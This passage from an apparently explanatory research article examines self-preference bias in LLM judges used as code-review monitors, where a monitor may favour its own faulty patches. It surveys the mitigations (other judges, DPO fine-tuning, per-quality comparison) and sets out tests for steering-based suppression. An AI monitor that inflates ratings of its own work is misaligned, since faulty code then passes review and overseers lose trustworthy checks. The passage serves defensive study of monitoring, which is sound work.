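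When the judge paraphrased the rival's answer into its own words, removing the difference in style altogether, both self-recognition and harmful self-preference increased. Mahbub and Feng conclude that, without a difference in style, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. Rewording can't solve this problem in code review either, because a monitor that shares the author's misunderstanding will still find the faulty patch convincing.

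### Changing the judge or the task

A different model is less likely to share that misunderstanding. Mahbub and Feng recommend that developers not let a model judge its own outputs, and that they use a majority vote of several judges. This avoids self-recognition, so developers don't need to suppress it. But the other model may be a weaker reviewer, or may be so closely related that it makes the same mistakes.

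Fine-tuning can correct a monitor's bias directly. In the steering study, DPO did far less damage than the vectors, but it fixed only half of the unjustified preferences. The correction may not carry over to other kinds of text, as with OLMo 2 7B after fine-tuning on news.

A developer can also change how the monitor reaches its verdict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers on separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict. To measure bias, they used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer and subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include the judge's answers. Comparing the qualities separately reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average.

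Reasoning before the verdict has given less consistent results. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues, who controlled for bad answers by other models, found that it helped in some cases but increased self-preference in the Qwen models.

### Tests for a suppression method

A suppression method should reduce bias on a measure that isolates it. For a monitor, one such measure compares its ratings of the same patch in its own turn and in a new conversation. Another compares its votes for its own faulty patches with its votes for other models' equally faulty ones. If the method is meant to work by suppressing self-recognition, the experimenter also has to show that self-recognition fell, and that random directions and directions for other biases have much less effect.

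The edit should also be judged on the monitor's accuracy. Lowering every rating by two points could bring the average inflation to zero without making the monitor any better at telling working patches from faulty ones. For GPT-5, success would mean raising the AUROC in its own turn from 0.89 towards the 0.99 it achieved in a new conversation. Negative steering can also affect answers unrelated to authorship, so the experimenter should report how often the edited monitor rejects good code, including code by other authors.

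Small losses of accuracy are easy to miss. If a monitor is right in 85% of 1,000 reviews, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a real one-point drop could look like chance. Testing the edited and unedited monitors on the same patches makes the comparison more precise, but a developer who reviews many thousands of changes may still need a larger test.

The edited monitor should also perform as well as before on unrelated tasks, such as following instructions and finding facts in a long file. The experimenter should then repeat the tests on programming languages, kinds of bug and rival models that were not used to build the method. Each new version of the monitor needs its own tests, because further training can change both its bias and the directions that an edit relies on.
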